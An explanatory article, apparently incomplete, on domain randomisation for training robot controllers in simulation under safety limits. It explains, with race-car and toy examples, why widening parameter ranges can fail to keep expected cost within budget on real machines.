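# Domain randomisation and safe transfer: why a wider parameter range can fail, and when pessimism is needed

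## How a policy is trained in randomised simulators under a safety limit

Domain randomisation is a method for training the control software of robots and other machines in simulation. Engineers run many copies of a simulator, give each copy slightly different physics (a heavier body, a slicker floor, a weaker motor) and train one controller to do well on average across all of them. They hope that the real machine will behave like one more copy. The method has helped to produce robot hands that manipulate objects, four-legged robots that cross rough ground and drones that race at champion level. However, a robot can complete its task and still break a safety limit. An obvious remedy is to randomise over a wider range of physics, but whether this works depends on how the training handles the limit.

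### Training in simulation and the sim-to-real gap

The controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts the controller to raise the score. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) notes that random trial and error can be dangerous on real hardware and often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could take thousands of hours to collect. In a simulator, a crash does no physical damage and samples can be collected quickly. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 200 million simulated steps take under an hour on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

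No simulator reproduces the world exactly, and the difference between simulated and real behaviour is called the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, trace it to many causes. Some are wrong numbers, such as a poorly measured friction coefficient. Others are missing physics. Most simulators treat robot links as perfectly rigid, simplify how surfaces stick and slip, and leave out the battery, although a drop in voltage weakens the motors. Training can make these errors more harmful, because a controller may score well in simulation by exploiting them.

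Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the sim-to-real gap from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between the rewards a given controller earns in simulation and in reality. A robot can have a small performance gap despite a large sim-to-real gap if its behaviour does not depend on what the simulator gets wrong. The direction of the error also matters for safety, because overstating the danger only makes the robot too careful, while understating it leads the robot to break its limit.

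### The race car as a constrained decision problem

A useful running example is a small remote-controlled race car, one of the machines on which As and colleagues ran their experiments. The car must drive to a goal without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. Its throttle strength, which governs how fast it can go, is uncertain.

The *state* is everything about the car that matters for what happens next, namely its position, orientation and velocities. The *action* is a pair of numbers for steering and throttle. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that chooses an action based on the state. Here it is a neural network. At each step the car receives a *reward* equal to how much closer it has moved to the goal, plus a bonus when it is within 0.3 of the goal's centre, minus small penalties for large or jerky actions.

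The *cost* is a separate number that measures unsafe events. While the car is touching an obstacle, the cost is the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so doubling the speed of a crash quadruples the cost. Each step outside the arena adds 1.

To score a whole run, one adds up the rewards and the costs, each weighted by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later events count for less:

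J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, and E is the average over everything random in a run, such as the starting position and any randomness in the policy or the car's motion. The discount also makes later collisions count less. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 enters the sum at only about 13 per cent of its full weight.

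The *budget* d is the most expected cost that the designers will accept. Together these pieces make a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose goal is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The designers could instead subtract the cost from the reward and maximise the difference, but they would have to decide in advance how much progress towards the goal a collision is worth. The constraint lets them state the limit directly. Because it limits only the average cost, it still allows some collisions when d is above zero.

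### Randomising the simulator

Nothing in the CMDP so far deals with the uncertain throttle. To bring it in, let ξ stand for one setting of the simulator's adjustable parameters. The parameter range Ξ is the set of settings that training can draw, and the training distribution μ gives the probability of drawing each one. In the default set-up of As and colleagues the car's throttle parameter lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Write J(π, ξ) and C(π, ξ) for the expected reward and cost of policy π in the simulator with setting ξ. Domain randomisation under a safety limit then means solving

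maximise Eμ[ J(π, ξ) ] subject to Eμ[ C(π, ξ) ] ≤ d,

where Eμ is the average over settings drawn from μ. One policy has to serve for every setting, and both the objective and the limit are averages across settings. The range alone does not fix the problem, since the same Ξ with a different μ gives different averages. The choice of μ is a practical matter too: some designers draw every value in a range with equal probability, while others draw masses or frictions on a logarithmic scale so that small values come up as often as large ones.

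Domain randomisation was first used without a safety limit. Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects on a table from crude simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions, and it then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. They hypothesised that with enough variety "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". They credit earlier groups with randomising physics, including one that varied friction and action delays to teach a robot to pivot a tool in its gripper.

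In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied the idea on a larger scale to the physics of a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm link, from a quarter to four times its default, and the damping of each joint, from a fifth to twenty times its default. They trained the policy to maximise average reward over the randomised simulators, without a safety constraint.

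Recent surveys still treat domain randomisation as a standard method. Aljalbout and colleagues place it among the most popular ways of dealing with the gap between simulation and reality, and *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) calls it widely adopted. *Physical AI* (2026) also includes it in its account of transfer, but cautions that even automatic schemes for adjusting the training distribution can change only the parameters that someone chose to randomise.

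According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually build a simulator close to the real system, calibrate it against measurements, and then randomise its parameters around the calibrated values so that the simulators cover the variation they expect in reality. Peng and colleagues did little calibration and relied on wide ranges instead, but their arm still performed its task.

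### One round of training

For the race car, a round of constrained training runs as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of settings from μ, say throttle values of 0.43, 0.51, 0.58 and so on, and gives one to each of many simulated cars.
2. All the cars drive at once under the current policy. Each keeps its throttle value for the whole run, and the policy does not receive that value as an input. The program records the state, action, reward and cost at every step.
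3. From these records the program updates two auxiliary networks, known as critics. One predicts the future reward from a given state and action, and the other predicts the future cost. Averaging the cost predictions over a sample of recorded states gives an estimate of the policy's expected cost.
4. The program compares this estimate with d and changes the policy accordingly.
5. The changed policy drives a new set of runs. After enough rounds the engineers freeze the policy and load it onto the real car.

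As and colleagues describe two ways to carry out step 4. In the first, CRPO, the next update lowers the cost if the estimated cost exceeds the budget d, and otherwise raises the reward. The second, the primal-dual method, maximises J − λ(C − d), where λ is the weight on cost. This weight rises while the estimated cost is over budget and falls, though never below zero, while it is under. Both methods compare d with a single estimate pooled from all the simulated cars, so the program never checks separately whether the car with throttle 0.58 is within budget.

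The policy does not receive the throttle value, so it can respond to a strong motor only if it can infer the motor's strength from the car's motion. For the same reason, Peng and colleagues gave their best policy a memory of past states and actions, from which it could infer the physics of the arm as it moved. For simplicity, As and colleagues use policies that depend only on the current state, though they acknowledge that the best policy under randomisation may need the history. A policy without memory must use one way of driving that is acceptable, on average, across weak and strong motors.

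### Three meanings of "safe after transfer"

If training ends with the averaged cost within the budget, people who call the policy safe on real cars may be making any of three claims.

*Fleet-average safety* means that the expected cost, averaged over all the cars in use, is at most d. This comes closest to what the training constraint expresses. If the throttle strengths of the real cars were distributed as in μ, and the simulator were otherwise exact, the fleet average would equal the average constrained in training. But the fleet average can be within the limit even when one car far exceeds it. If d is 5, and nine cars have an expected cost of 2 while a tenth has an expected cost of 30, the fleet average is 4.8, although the tenth car is at six times the limit.

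*Single-machine expected safety* means that this particular car, whatever its throttle, satisfies C(π, real) ≤ d. As and colleagues aim for this zero-shot, meaning from the first real run, with no training on the real system. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, individual runs can still exceed it. A car that collects no cost in 19 runs out of 20 and a cost of 90 in the other has an expected cost of 4.5, and so passes.

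*Single-machine high-probability safety* rules out most of those bad days. It requires that

P( total cost of a run on this car ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ

for some small δ, such as 0.01. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists limits on the probability of exceeding a cost threshold beside limits on expected cost, as two kinds of constraint on accumulated cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the extreme case, in which the total must stay under the threshold with probability 1.

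A single machine can meet either the expected-cost limit or the high-probability limit without meeting the other, even when both use the same budget. The car with one high-cost run in twenty meets the expected-cost limit but fails a 99 per cent guarantee. A car with zero cost in 99.5 per cent of runs and a cost of 2,000 in the rest meets the guarantee, but its expected cost is 10, twice the budget.

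A tighter limit on the average cost can also limit the probability of exceeding the budget d. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches the value k with probability at most m/k. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of at most δd keeps the chance of exceeding d to at most δ. This condition is strict, since with δ = 0.01 the expected cost must be at most a hundredth of the budget.

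*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly uses a limit on expected cost to limit the probability of entering the unsafe region. Over a run of T + 1 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must be at most zero. The deductions add up to δ over the run, so without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps must be at most δ. The probability of any unsafe step is then also at most δ. The converse does not hold, because a policy that enters the unsafe region in a fraction δ of its runs but stays there for ten steps each time meets the probability limit and exceeds the expected cost limit.

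These conversions turn one kind of guarantee into another for a single, known system. If the expectation is taken in a simulator, the guarantee covers only that simulator. As and colleagues tried a training method designed to meet the budget with high probability. They used a simulated pole-balancing task whose test physics differed from the training physics, and plain domain randomisation still went over budget.

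Good task performance is different from all three. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, researchers usually judge transfer by success rate, accumulated reward or task-specific measures, and two policies with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. In the puck experiment by Peng and colleagues, a policy without memory, trained without randomisation, succeeded in none of 10 trials on the real arm. With randomisation, the same kind of policy succeeded in 67 per cent of 12 trials, and the policy with memory in 89 per cent of 28. Even with so few trials, this is strong evidence that randomising the physics helps a robot do its task. But a trial counted as a success if the puck ended within 7 cm of the target, however hard the arm had pressed on the table or however fast it had swung, so the results do not show whether the arm would have kept to a limit on force or speed.

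As and colleagues widened the range of throttle strengths in simulation from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the car still broke its safety limit. A wider range could plausibly help with limits for the same reason it could help with tasks. If the true throttle strength might lie outside 0.4 to 0.6, the wider range makes it more likely that the policy has trained on something like the real car, and a policy trained on strong motors should brake in time. One failure does not settle whether enlarging Ξ can secure a limit on the fleet average, on one machine's expected cost or on one machine's chance of a bad run, so each needs to be considered separately.

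## What a wider range does to a safety limit on average cost

Widening the range of throttle strengths adds stronger motors to training, but it usually adds weaker ones too, and the safety constraint averages the cost over both. The limit becomes stricter for a given policy only if the policy's average cost is higher in the new settings than in the old ones. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe domain randomisation as risk-neutral towards model uncertainty, meaning that only the average cost counts, however much the cost varies between simulators.

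### Curvature and the centre of the range

A constructed example shows how the width of the range enters the average. Keep the race car's policy fixed and suppose that its expected cost at throttle ξ is

C(ξ) = 10 + 20(ξ − 0.5) + k(ξ − 0.5)².

The budget is 10 and the real car's throttle is 0.6. At ξ = 0.5 the policy costs exactly 10, and a slightly stronger motor costs slightly more. The number k sets the curvature. If k is positive, the cost climbs faster and faster as the throttle increases, and if k is negative, it begins to level off. The engineers draw ξ from a range of width w with its centre at 0.5, and every value in the range is equally likely. The middle term then averages to zero, because every motor above 0.5 has an equally likely counterpart the same distance below. The average of (ξ − 0.5)² over the range is w²/12, so

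Eμ[ C(ξ) ] = 10 + kw²/12.

With k = 0 the cost is a straight line and the average is 10 at every width. The policy meets the limit whether the range is 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.1 to 0.9, but its cost on the real car is 12. According to As and colleagues, this averaging over dynamics is one reason why the cost can be lower in simulation than in reality.

A wider range helps when k = 50. At a width of 0.8 the average is 12.67, so the policy fails the test, and the average is slightly above the real cost of 12.5. When k = −10, a wider range does harm because it lowers the average, from 9.97 at a width of 0.2 to 9.47 at a width of 0.8. The policy then appears to be further below the limit, although its real cost stays at 11.9.

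Both kinds of curvature could occur on the race car. Collision costs grow with the square of the car's speed, so they curve upwards with motor strength if a stronger motor makes the car proportionally faster. The cost of leaving the arena levels off, because once a car spends most of its run outside, a stronger motor can add little to that cost.

For a single parameter drawn uniformly, there is an exact rule. Write A(w) for the average at width w and m for the centre of the range. Then

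dA/dw = (1/w) × [ ½C(m + w/2) + ½C(m − w/2) − A(w) ].

Widening the range therefore raises the average cost exactly when the mean of the costs at its two edges exceeds the current average. This is true at every width if the cost curve bends upwards throughout, and at no width if it bends downwards throughout. If the curve bends upwards near the centre and flattens further out, the average can rise and then fall as the range widens.

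The average cost can rise as the range widens and still be too low to protect the car. With k = 50, the range from 0.4 to 0.6 contains the real throttle, but the average cost over that range is only 10.17, while the real cost is 12.5. The average does not reach 12.5 until the range is about 0.77 wide.

The position of the centre can matter more than the width. In the straight-line case, the average depends only on the centre. If the engineers extend the original range upwards, to 0.4–0.8, the average becomes 12, which matches the real cost. If they extend it downwards, to 0.2–0.6, the average drops to 8. Both new ranges have the same width and contain the real car. Engineers can therefore protect the car by shifting the range towards strong motors, which are the dangerous ones. The protection then comes from giving strong motors extra weight in the average, so the engineers need to know beforehand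 that those motors are dangerous.

The centre of the range can also move by accident. If the range runs from a quarter of the measured mass to four times that mass, its midpoint is 2.125 times the measured value, so sampling it uniformly trains mostly on bodies heavier than the measured one. Sampling uniformly on a logarithmic scale still gives a mean of 1.35 times the measured mass. This shift makes the safety limit stricter if heavy bodies are dangerous and looser if light ones are.

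### Dilution in many parameters

With several parameters, a wider range can also make a known danger rarer. Suppose a car is dangerous only when the motor is strong, the floor is slick and the delay between command and response is long. In the original range, this combination has a probability of 1 per cent and an expected cost of 400, so it adds 4 to the average. If everything else adds 7, the policy's average cost is 11, which exceeds a budget of 10.

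Now the engineers double all three ranges. If the dangerous region stays the same size and they still draw settings uniformly and independently, the region's probability falls by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, to 0.125 per cent. Its contribution to the average cost falls to 0.5, although the dangerous car is as dangerous as before. If the other settings still add about 7, the total is about 7.5 and the policy passes.

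The calculation assumes that the wider range adds no new dangerous settings. If every floor more slippery than those in the old range is dangerous too, the average cost may rise. Dilution is a problem when the danger is confined to one part of the range, which is common when an accident requires two effects to combine and those effects can cancel out at other parameter values.

The effect grows quickly with the number of parameters. Doubling the ranges of ten parameters makes a fixed pocket 1,024 times rarer. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) likewise notes that, with many continuous parameters, uniform randomisation has an exponentially small chance of drawing a simulator close to the real system. Designers then need strong prior knowledge of the real system to choose the training distribution, although a wide range was supposed to make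 such knowledge unnecessary.

A rare danger can also be absent from a whole round of training. With 128 simulated cars per batch, the chance that no car has the dangerous combination is about 28 per cent in the original range and about 85 per cent after the doubling. Most rounds after the doubling therefore give the program no new data on the danger, and its cost estimate depends on how well the cost critic has retained the few earlier cases.

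### Retraining against the average

So far the policy has stayed fixed, but in practice the engineers train again after changing the range. A faster car usually earns more reward, so if easy settings bring the average cost below the budget, training can make the car faster until the average reaches the budget again. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective can push a system towards violations when extreme motions work better than slower, safer ones.

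Suppose that retraining can only make the policy more or less aggressive, and that this multiplies its cost by the same factor at every throttle. Training then adjusts the policy until its average cost is exactly 10. The race car's real costs are then as follows.

| Curvature k | Average before retraining, width 0.2 | Average before retraining, width 0.8 | Real cost after retraining, width 0.2 | Real cost after retraining, width 0.8 |
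|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| 50 | 10.17 | 12.67 | 12.30 | 9.87 |
| −10 | 9.97 | 9.47 | 11.94 | 12.57 |

When k = 50, the wider range brings the real car within budget, but when k = −10, it makes the car more dangerous than the narrow range did. The damage is larger in the three-parameter example, where retraining on the original ranges lowers the cost of the dangerous combination from 400 to 364, but retraining on the doubled ranges raises it to 533.

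Real training can also shift cost from one setting to another. In the primal-dual method, each setting's probability multiplies both its reward and its cost. When widening makes a dangerous combination eight times rarer, its collisions count an eighth as much. Fast driving still earns its full reward on the common settings, so a policy that neglects the rare combination becomes more attractive.

A finite sample of settings creates further slack. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best score on n sampled settings is, on average, at least as high as the best score any single policy can achieve over the whole distribution. They call the difference the simulation optimisation bias, which arises because the optimiser fits the policy to the particular settings sampled.

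In their example, a person strapped into a vertical catapult does not know whether the planet is Mars or Venus. The person chooses how far to extend the spring and wants to fly as low as possible. The height is proportional to (θ − x)², where θ is the chosen extension and x is a rest value that differs between the planets. If the sample happens to contain only Mars, the optimiser sets θ to the rest value for Mars and the predicted height is zero, but the person would still be launched into the air on Venus.

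Muratore and colleagues also show that the expected value of their estimate of a policy's shortfall, an upper bound on the true shortfall, does not increase as n grows. Their theorem concerns reward, but the same error can affect a cost limit, since a policy can meet the limit on the sampled settings and exceed it over the full range. Drawing a fresh batch in every round, as the race car's training does, reduces this error. A wider range can increase it again, because the same number of samples covers the range more thinly.

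### When hard settings make the policy too cautious

Adding high-cost settings has the opposite effect. In the k = 50 row of the table, retraining on the wide range cuts the policy's aggressiveness by about a fifth. The same policy controls every car, so the cars with ordinary motors slow down too. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the robot that matches the engineers' best measurements. It recommends identifying the important dynamics as accurately as practical, then randomising over the remaining uncertainty.

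Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, compared three sets of ranges for a full-sized walking robot. The narrow set varied friction and link mass by up to 20 per cent either way and allowed delays of up to 5 milliseconds. The wide set raised these limits to 60 per cent and 15 milliseconds, and a third set lay in between. The typical error in forward speed was 0.345 metres per second with the narrow ranges, 0.201 with the intermediate ones and 0.265 with the wide ones. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed.

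On this robot, some widening of the range helped considerably, but further widening reversed part of the gain. Cha and colleagues attribute the loss to conservative behaviour. They measured how well the robot followed commands, so the result is evidence of worse performance and leaves open whether the more cautious policy was also safer.

Wide ranges can also prevent training from finding a useful policy. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a simulated arm to open a cabinet drawer and varied the cabinet's sideways position. The arm learned to open the drawer when the standard deviation of the position was 2 cm. As they raised it towards 10 cm, the arm still reached the handle but failed to pull the drawer open. The policy received the handle's position as an input, so it had the information it needed. The network was small and trained for 200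 iterations, and a longer run might have succeeded.

In Chebotar and colleagues' second example, the arm had to swing a peg on a rope into a hole. The wide distribution included pegs too large for the hole and ropes too short to reach it. No policy can solve such cases, so more training would not have helped. They also found that very wide ranges could break the physics simulation, with several of the robot's joints driven to their limits.

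Impossible tasks can cause two problems when average cost is limited. If some settings make cost unavoidable, they may use up the budget and leave no policy that satisfies the constraint. If the policy can avoid cost by standing still, training may settle on a policy that does little in any setting. For example, a stationary car hits nothing, so it meets any limit on collisions. A walking robot or a drone cannot avoid cost this way, because it will probably fall if its policy fails to learn the task.

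Gradual widening deals with part of the problem. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, start from easier conditions and spread out the training distribution only while the policy still succeeds often enough. Formally, they

maximise H(μ) subject to P( success ) ≥ α,

where H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, and α is a success rate that the engineers choose. Each update may change the distribution only slightly. If the estimated success rate falls below α, the method moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated rate. In simulation, the resulting policies solved standard tasks over a much wider range of dynamics than policies from the methods they compared, and a real robot arm pushed a box whose weight and balance were unknown.

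Engineers could define success as a run that stays within the cost budget, and training would then stop widening the distribution before the policy became overly cautious or failed too often. But the success rate is still an average over μ, so with α = 0.9 a policy could exceed the budget on every run in a tenth of the settings and the distribution would keep widening.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* stresses memory in its theory of successful transfer. A policy with memory loses less performance because it can limit faster driving to weak motors. However, the safety limit still applies to the average cost. If risky driving earns the most reward on strong motors, a policy that recognises them can drive riskily there and still meet the limit by keeping costs low on other motors.

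### What the averaged limit secures

An averaged limit does offer some protection, because Markov's inequality applies across systems as it does across runs. If the average expected cost over μ is at most d, then at most half of the systems drawn from μ can have an expected cost of 2d or more, and at most a tenth can have 10d or more. A wider range does not improve these fractions. The inequality also allows small overruns on almost every system. With a limit of 10, for example, 99 per cent of the systems could cost 10.1 if the remaining 1 per cent cost 0.1. For a fixed policy, by contrast, widening the range can only raise the worst cost or leave it unchanged.

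The protection also weakens when the range extends beyond the machines that actually exist. Suppose that the real cars' throttles are spread evenly over 0.4 to 0.6, while training draws evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. Only a quarter of the training draws then resemble real cars. If all the cost falls on that quarter, the real cars can have an average cost of 4d while the training average is d. In general, if no setting is more than M times as common among the real machines as in training, then

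average cost of the real machines ≤ M × Eμ[ C(π, ξ) ] ≤ M × d.

When μ matches the real machines, M is 1 and their average cost is within budget. Doubling the width of three parameter ranges that already matched raises M to 8.

The averaged constraint is the right one when the limit concerns a fleet's average cost and μ describes that fleet. For example, suppose a firm has a thousand delivery robots that sometimes scrape walls, and it pays for the repainting. Its bill is a thousand times the fleet average, so one robot's low costs offset another's high costs. A separate limit on each robot would slow down robots whose scrapes the firm has already budgeted for. The firm should fit μ to its robots as closely as it can, because making μ wider than the fleet would only distort the estimate of average cost.

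The defence holds only if μ describes differences between the robots. Often μ instead describes the engineers' uncertainty about something all the robots share, such as the true strength of the type of motor they all use. Suppose the engineers consider two strengths equally likely, and the policy has a cost of 0 with one and 20 with the other. The average cost under μ is 10, but the fleet's average will be either 0 or 20, however many robots it has.

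A single machine is in the same position. Its throttle is fixed, so if the expected cost is 12 on one run, it is 12 on the next. The choice of trained policy can add to the uncertainty. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), a study of how to choose more informative training settings, tested five policies trained independently with uniform randomisation on a real robot arm for each of two tasks. Their performance was unpredictable and varied more from policy to policy than that of policies trained with the study's own method. The study measured task performance on a handful of policies, so it is only indirect evidence about safety, but an engineer who installs one policy on one robot cannot rely on the average over several.

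Limiting the average cost is reasonable when the range comes from measurements and μ expresses what the engineers believe about this machine. The average is then the cost they should expect, and they have to decide before they know more. This justification is weaker when they widen the range for robustness, because few engineers who move from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 believe that a throttle of 0.1 is as likely as one of 0.5. The easy settings then lower the average, which no longer represents the cost anyone expects.

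Even with honest beliefs about which machines are possible, limiting the average cost across them does not limit the cost on the real one. Suppose that the cost is 1 for an accident that destroys the machine or injures someone, and that the limit allows an average accident chance of 1 per cent per run. If half of the plausible settings have a 2 per cent chance and the others have none, the policy passes. But if the real machine is one of the dangerous ones, its chance of an accident within 100 runs is about 87 per cent. If the damage were minor and repairable, the owner could notice the excess after a few incidents and slow the machine down, but when the first accident is irreversible, the owner learns of the excess too late to prevent the harm.

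## When the real system differs in ways no parameter describes

The calculations so far assumed that some throttle setting reproduces the real car exactly, even if the engineers do not know which one. The only possible error was then a wrong parameter value, which a wider range can correct. In a simulated experiment in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026), for example, a parameter's true value was 2.0, but the range was centred on a poor first estimate and ended at 1.5. A wide enough range would have included 2.0.

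Structural mismatch is a difference between simulator and reality that no setting of the randomised parameters can reproduce, so fitting masses and lengths more accurately does not remove it. The same paper gives unmodelled friction, backlash (play between gears), delay and contact as examples, and describes such mismatch as the dominant error in transfer to real systems.

### Cars that cannot skid

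As and colleagues built a structural mismatch into their simulated race-car task. The training cars followed a simplified "bicycle" model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and leaves out how the tyres interact with the ground. The test car followed a more realistic model with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics, taken from *AMZ Driverless* (2019), an account of a full autonomous racing system. The test car therefore had physics that none of the training cars had, even when As and colleagues widened the throttle range to 0.1–0.9, and it still broke its limit.

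The plain kinematic bicycle model, whose equations appear in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020), shows what goes missing. The car turns at the rate

turn rate = (v / l) × sin β,

where v is the speed, l is the distance from the centre of gravity to the rear axle, and β is an angle that depends only on the steering and the car's dimensions. The radius of the turn is the speed divided by the turn rate, or l / sin β. The speed cancels out, so a faster car follows the same arc in less time. The model contains neither mass nor tyre forces, and it is accurate only at low speeds.

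On a real car, the tyres must supply the sideways force that holds the car on the arc. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, they can hold a turn of 1 metre radius up to about 2.2 metres per second. At 3 metres per second, the tightest turn they can hold has a radius of about 1.8 metres, so the car slides wide. In the simulator, a stronger throttle setting makes the car reach 3 metres per second sooner, but the car still follows the 1-metre arc. Training on every throttle setting from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore never exposes the policy to a skid or to a collision with an obstacle just outside the arc.

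Other parameters can imitate part of the effect. A longer simulated car turns more widely, so some length gives the right arc at 3 metres per second. But a car of that length turns too widely at walking pace, so no single length is right at both speeds. After driving slowly, a policy with memory could wrongly infer that it is controlling a short, agile car and then take the next corner at full speed.

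*SceneFactory* (2026) directly tests how much leaving out such physics can reduce a policy's success. One driving policy trained on a bicycle model and another on a simulated car with suspension and sideways slip, with the same scenes, observations and rewards. The first policy succeeded in 100 per cent of runs on the bicycle model but in only 47.3 per cent on the detailed car. The second succeeded in 99.5 per cent of runs on the bicycle model. The first policy's drop came entirely from the change of vehicle model, although both cars were simulated and the figures measure only task success.

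Adding tyre dynamics to the simulator reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) used a simulated race car with both motor and tyre dynamics, but the simulator still modelled drifts inaccurately, and the real car overshot its goal. According to *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a car's behaviour also depends on tyre temperature, tyre pressure, road surface and load, and modelling all of these effects accurately is infeasible.

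### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues prove a bound that separates what training measures from what it leaves out. In the notation used so far, it is

C(π, real) ≤ Eμ[ C(π, ξ) ] + γL/(1 − γ) × Eμ[ G(π, ξ) ].

The first term on the right is the average simulated cost, which training keeps below the budget. In the second term, G(π, ξ) is the average one-step error of simulator ξ over the states and actions that policy π produces in that simulator. The discount factor γ gives earlier steps more weight in this average.

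The one-step error is the Wasserstein distance between the simulator's and the real car's probability distributions over next states, for a given state and action. If each distribution were a heap of sand, this would be the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one heap into the other. When neither system has any randomness, it is the distance between the two next states.

The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the expected future cost on the real car can change when the starting state moves by one unit. L is large when the car is driving beside a wall, because a few centimetres can determine whether it crashes, and small in an empty arena.

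The proof uses runs that start in the simulator and finish on the real car. Let H(t) be the expected cost when the first t steps follow simulator ξ and all later steps follow the real dynamics. H(0) is the real cost, and as t grows, H(t) approaches the simulated cost. H(t) and H(t + 1) differ only in step t + 1, which follows the real dynamics in H(t) and the simulator in H(t + 1). After that step, both runs follow the real dynamics, but they may start from different states.

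The change from H(t) to H(t + 1) is therefore at most γᵗ⁺¹ × L × the average one-step error over the states that the policy reaches in the simulator after t steps. Adding up these changes for every t gives the gap between simulated and real cost. The discount weights γ + γ² + … sum to γ/(1 − γ), which is the factor in front. Averaging over μ completes the proof.

Small errors can add up to a large gap. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. If L is 50 and the average one-step error is 0.001, the second term is about 5. A policy with a simulated cost of 10 could then have a real cost of up to 15.

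Keeping the first term within budget does not limit the second, because the second depends on the real dynamics, which no simulated run contains. The second term also depends on the policy. A slow car stays in states where the kinematic model is accurate, while a car that corners at full speed spends much of its time in states where the model is wrong. Both can have the same simulated cost, so ordinary domain randomisation does not penalise the policy for switching from slow driving to fast cornering. As and colleagues use the bound to design an extra cost that penalises this switch.

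The second term can grow as the parameter range widens. Suppose the true throttle is 0.5 and a simulator's one-step error is proportional to the distance between its throttle and 0.5. Widening the range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 then makes the average error about four times as large. The wider range therefore gives a weaker guarantee, although the policy may not be more dangerous, because the bound is only an upper limit.

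The bound also explains why domain randomisation can work even when no training variation exactly matches the real system. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes it as useful when the real system falls within, or near, the variations in training. If the one-step errors are small in the states the policy visits and L is moderate, the real cost can be only slightly above the simulated cost.

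However, a finite L is a strong assumption. The race car's cost jumps from zero to the full kinetic energy when the car touches an obstacle, so two cars in almost the same position can have very different costs, and strictly, no finite L covers that jump. For costs of this kind, the bound is more useful for explaining where extra cost comes from than for calculating a safe margin.

### A failure with identical simulators

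A small example by As and colleagues shows that even simulators close to reality can lead to a violation. The system starts in state 0, where the policy chooses action a₁ or a₂. The system then moves to state 1 or state 2 and stays there forever. Every step in state 1 earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. In state 2, the reward and cost are both zero.

In every simulator, a₁ leads to state 1 with probability 0.5 + ε, and a₂ leads there with probability 0.5. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. With ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, reaching state 1 has a total cost of 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9, and the budget formula from As and colleagues gives 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

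| Action | Chance of state 1 in every simulator | Simulated cost | Real chance of state 1 | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| a₂ | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Reward equals cost in this example, so training selects the action with the higher chance of state 1, provided it meets the budget. Because a₁ costs exactly 5.4 in simulation, training selects it over the safe action, a₂, but the real cost of a₁ is 6.3, which exceeds the budget.

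The bound is exact in this example. The real next-state distribution differs from the simulated one by moving a probability of 0.1 across a distance of 1, so the one-step error is 0.1 in the starting state and zero afterwards. The starting state has a discounted weight of 0.1, so the average error is 0.01. L is 10 because the future cost is 10 from state 1 and 0 from state 2. The second term is therefore 9 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.9, and adding it to the simulated cost of 5.4 gives the real cost of 6.3.

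All the simulators are identical, so the choice of μ makes no difference. Requiring the policy to meet the limit in the worst simulator makes no difference either, because the worst simulated cost of a₁ is still 5.4. A worst-case method can help only if its uncertainty set includes dynamics that none of the simulators have. If the set allows the chance of reaching state 1 to be up to 0.1 higher than in the simulators, the worst cost of a₁ becomes 6.3 and that of a₂ becomes 5.4, so the method picks a₂.

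As and colleagues designed the example to produce a failure, and the overrun shrinks as the error does. The real cost is about 17 per cent over budget at ε = 0.1 and about 2 per cent over at ε = 0.01. The example proves that closeness to reality does not guarantee safety, but it does not show that large violations are common.

### How training finds simulator errors

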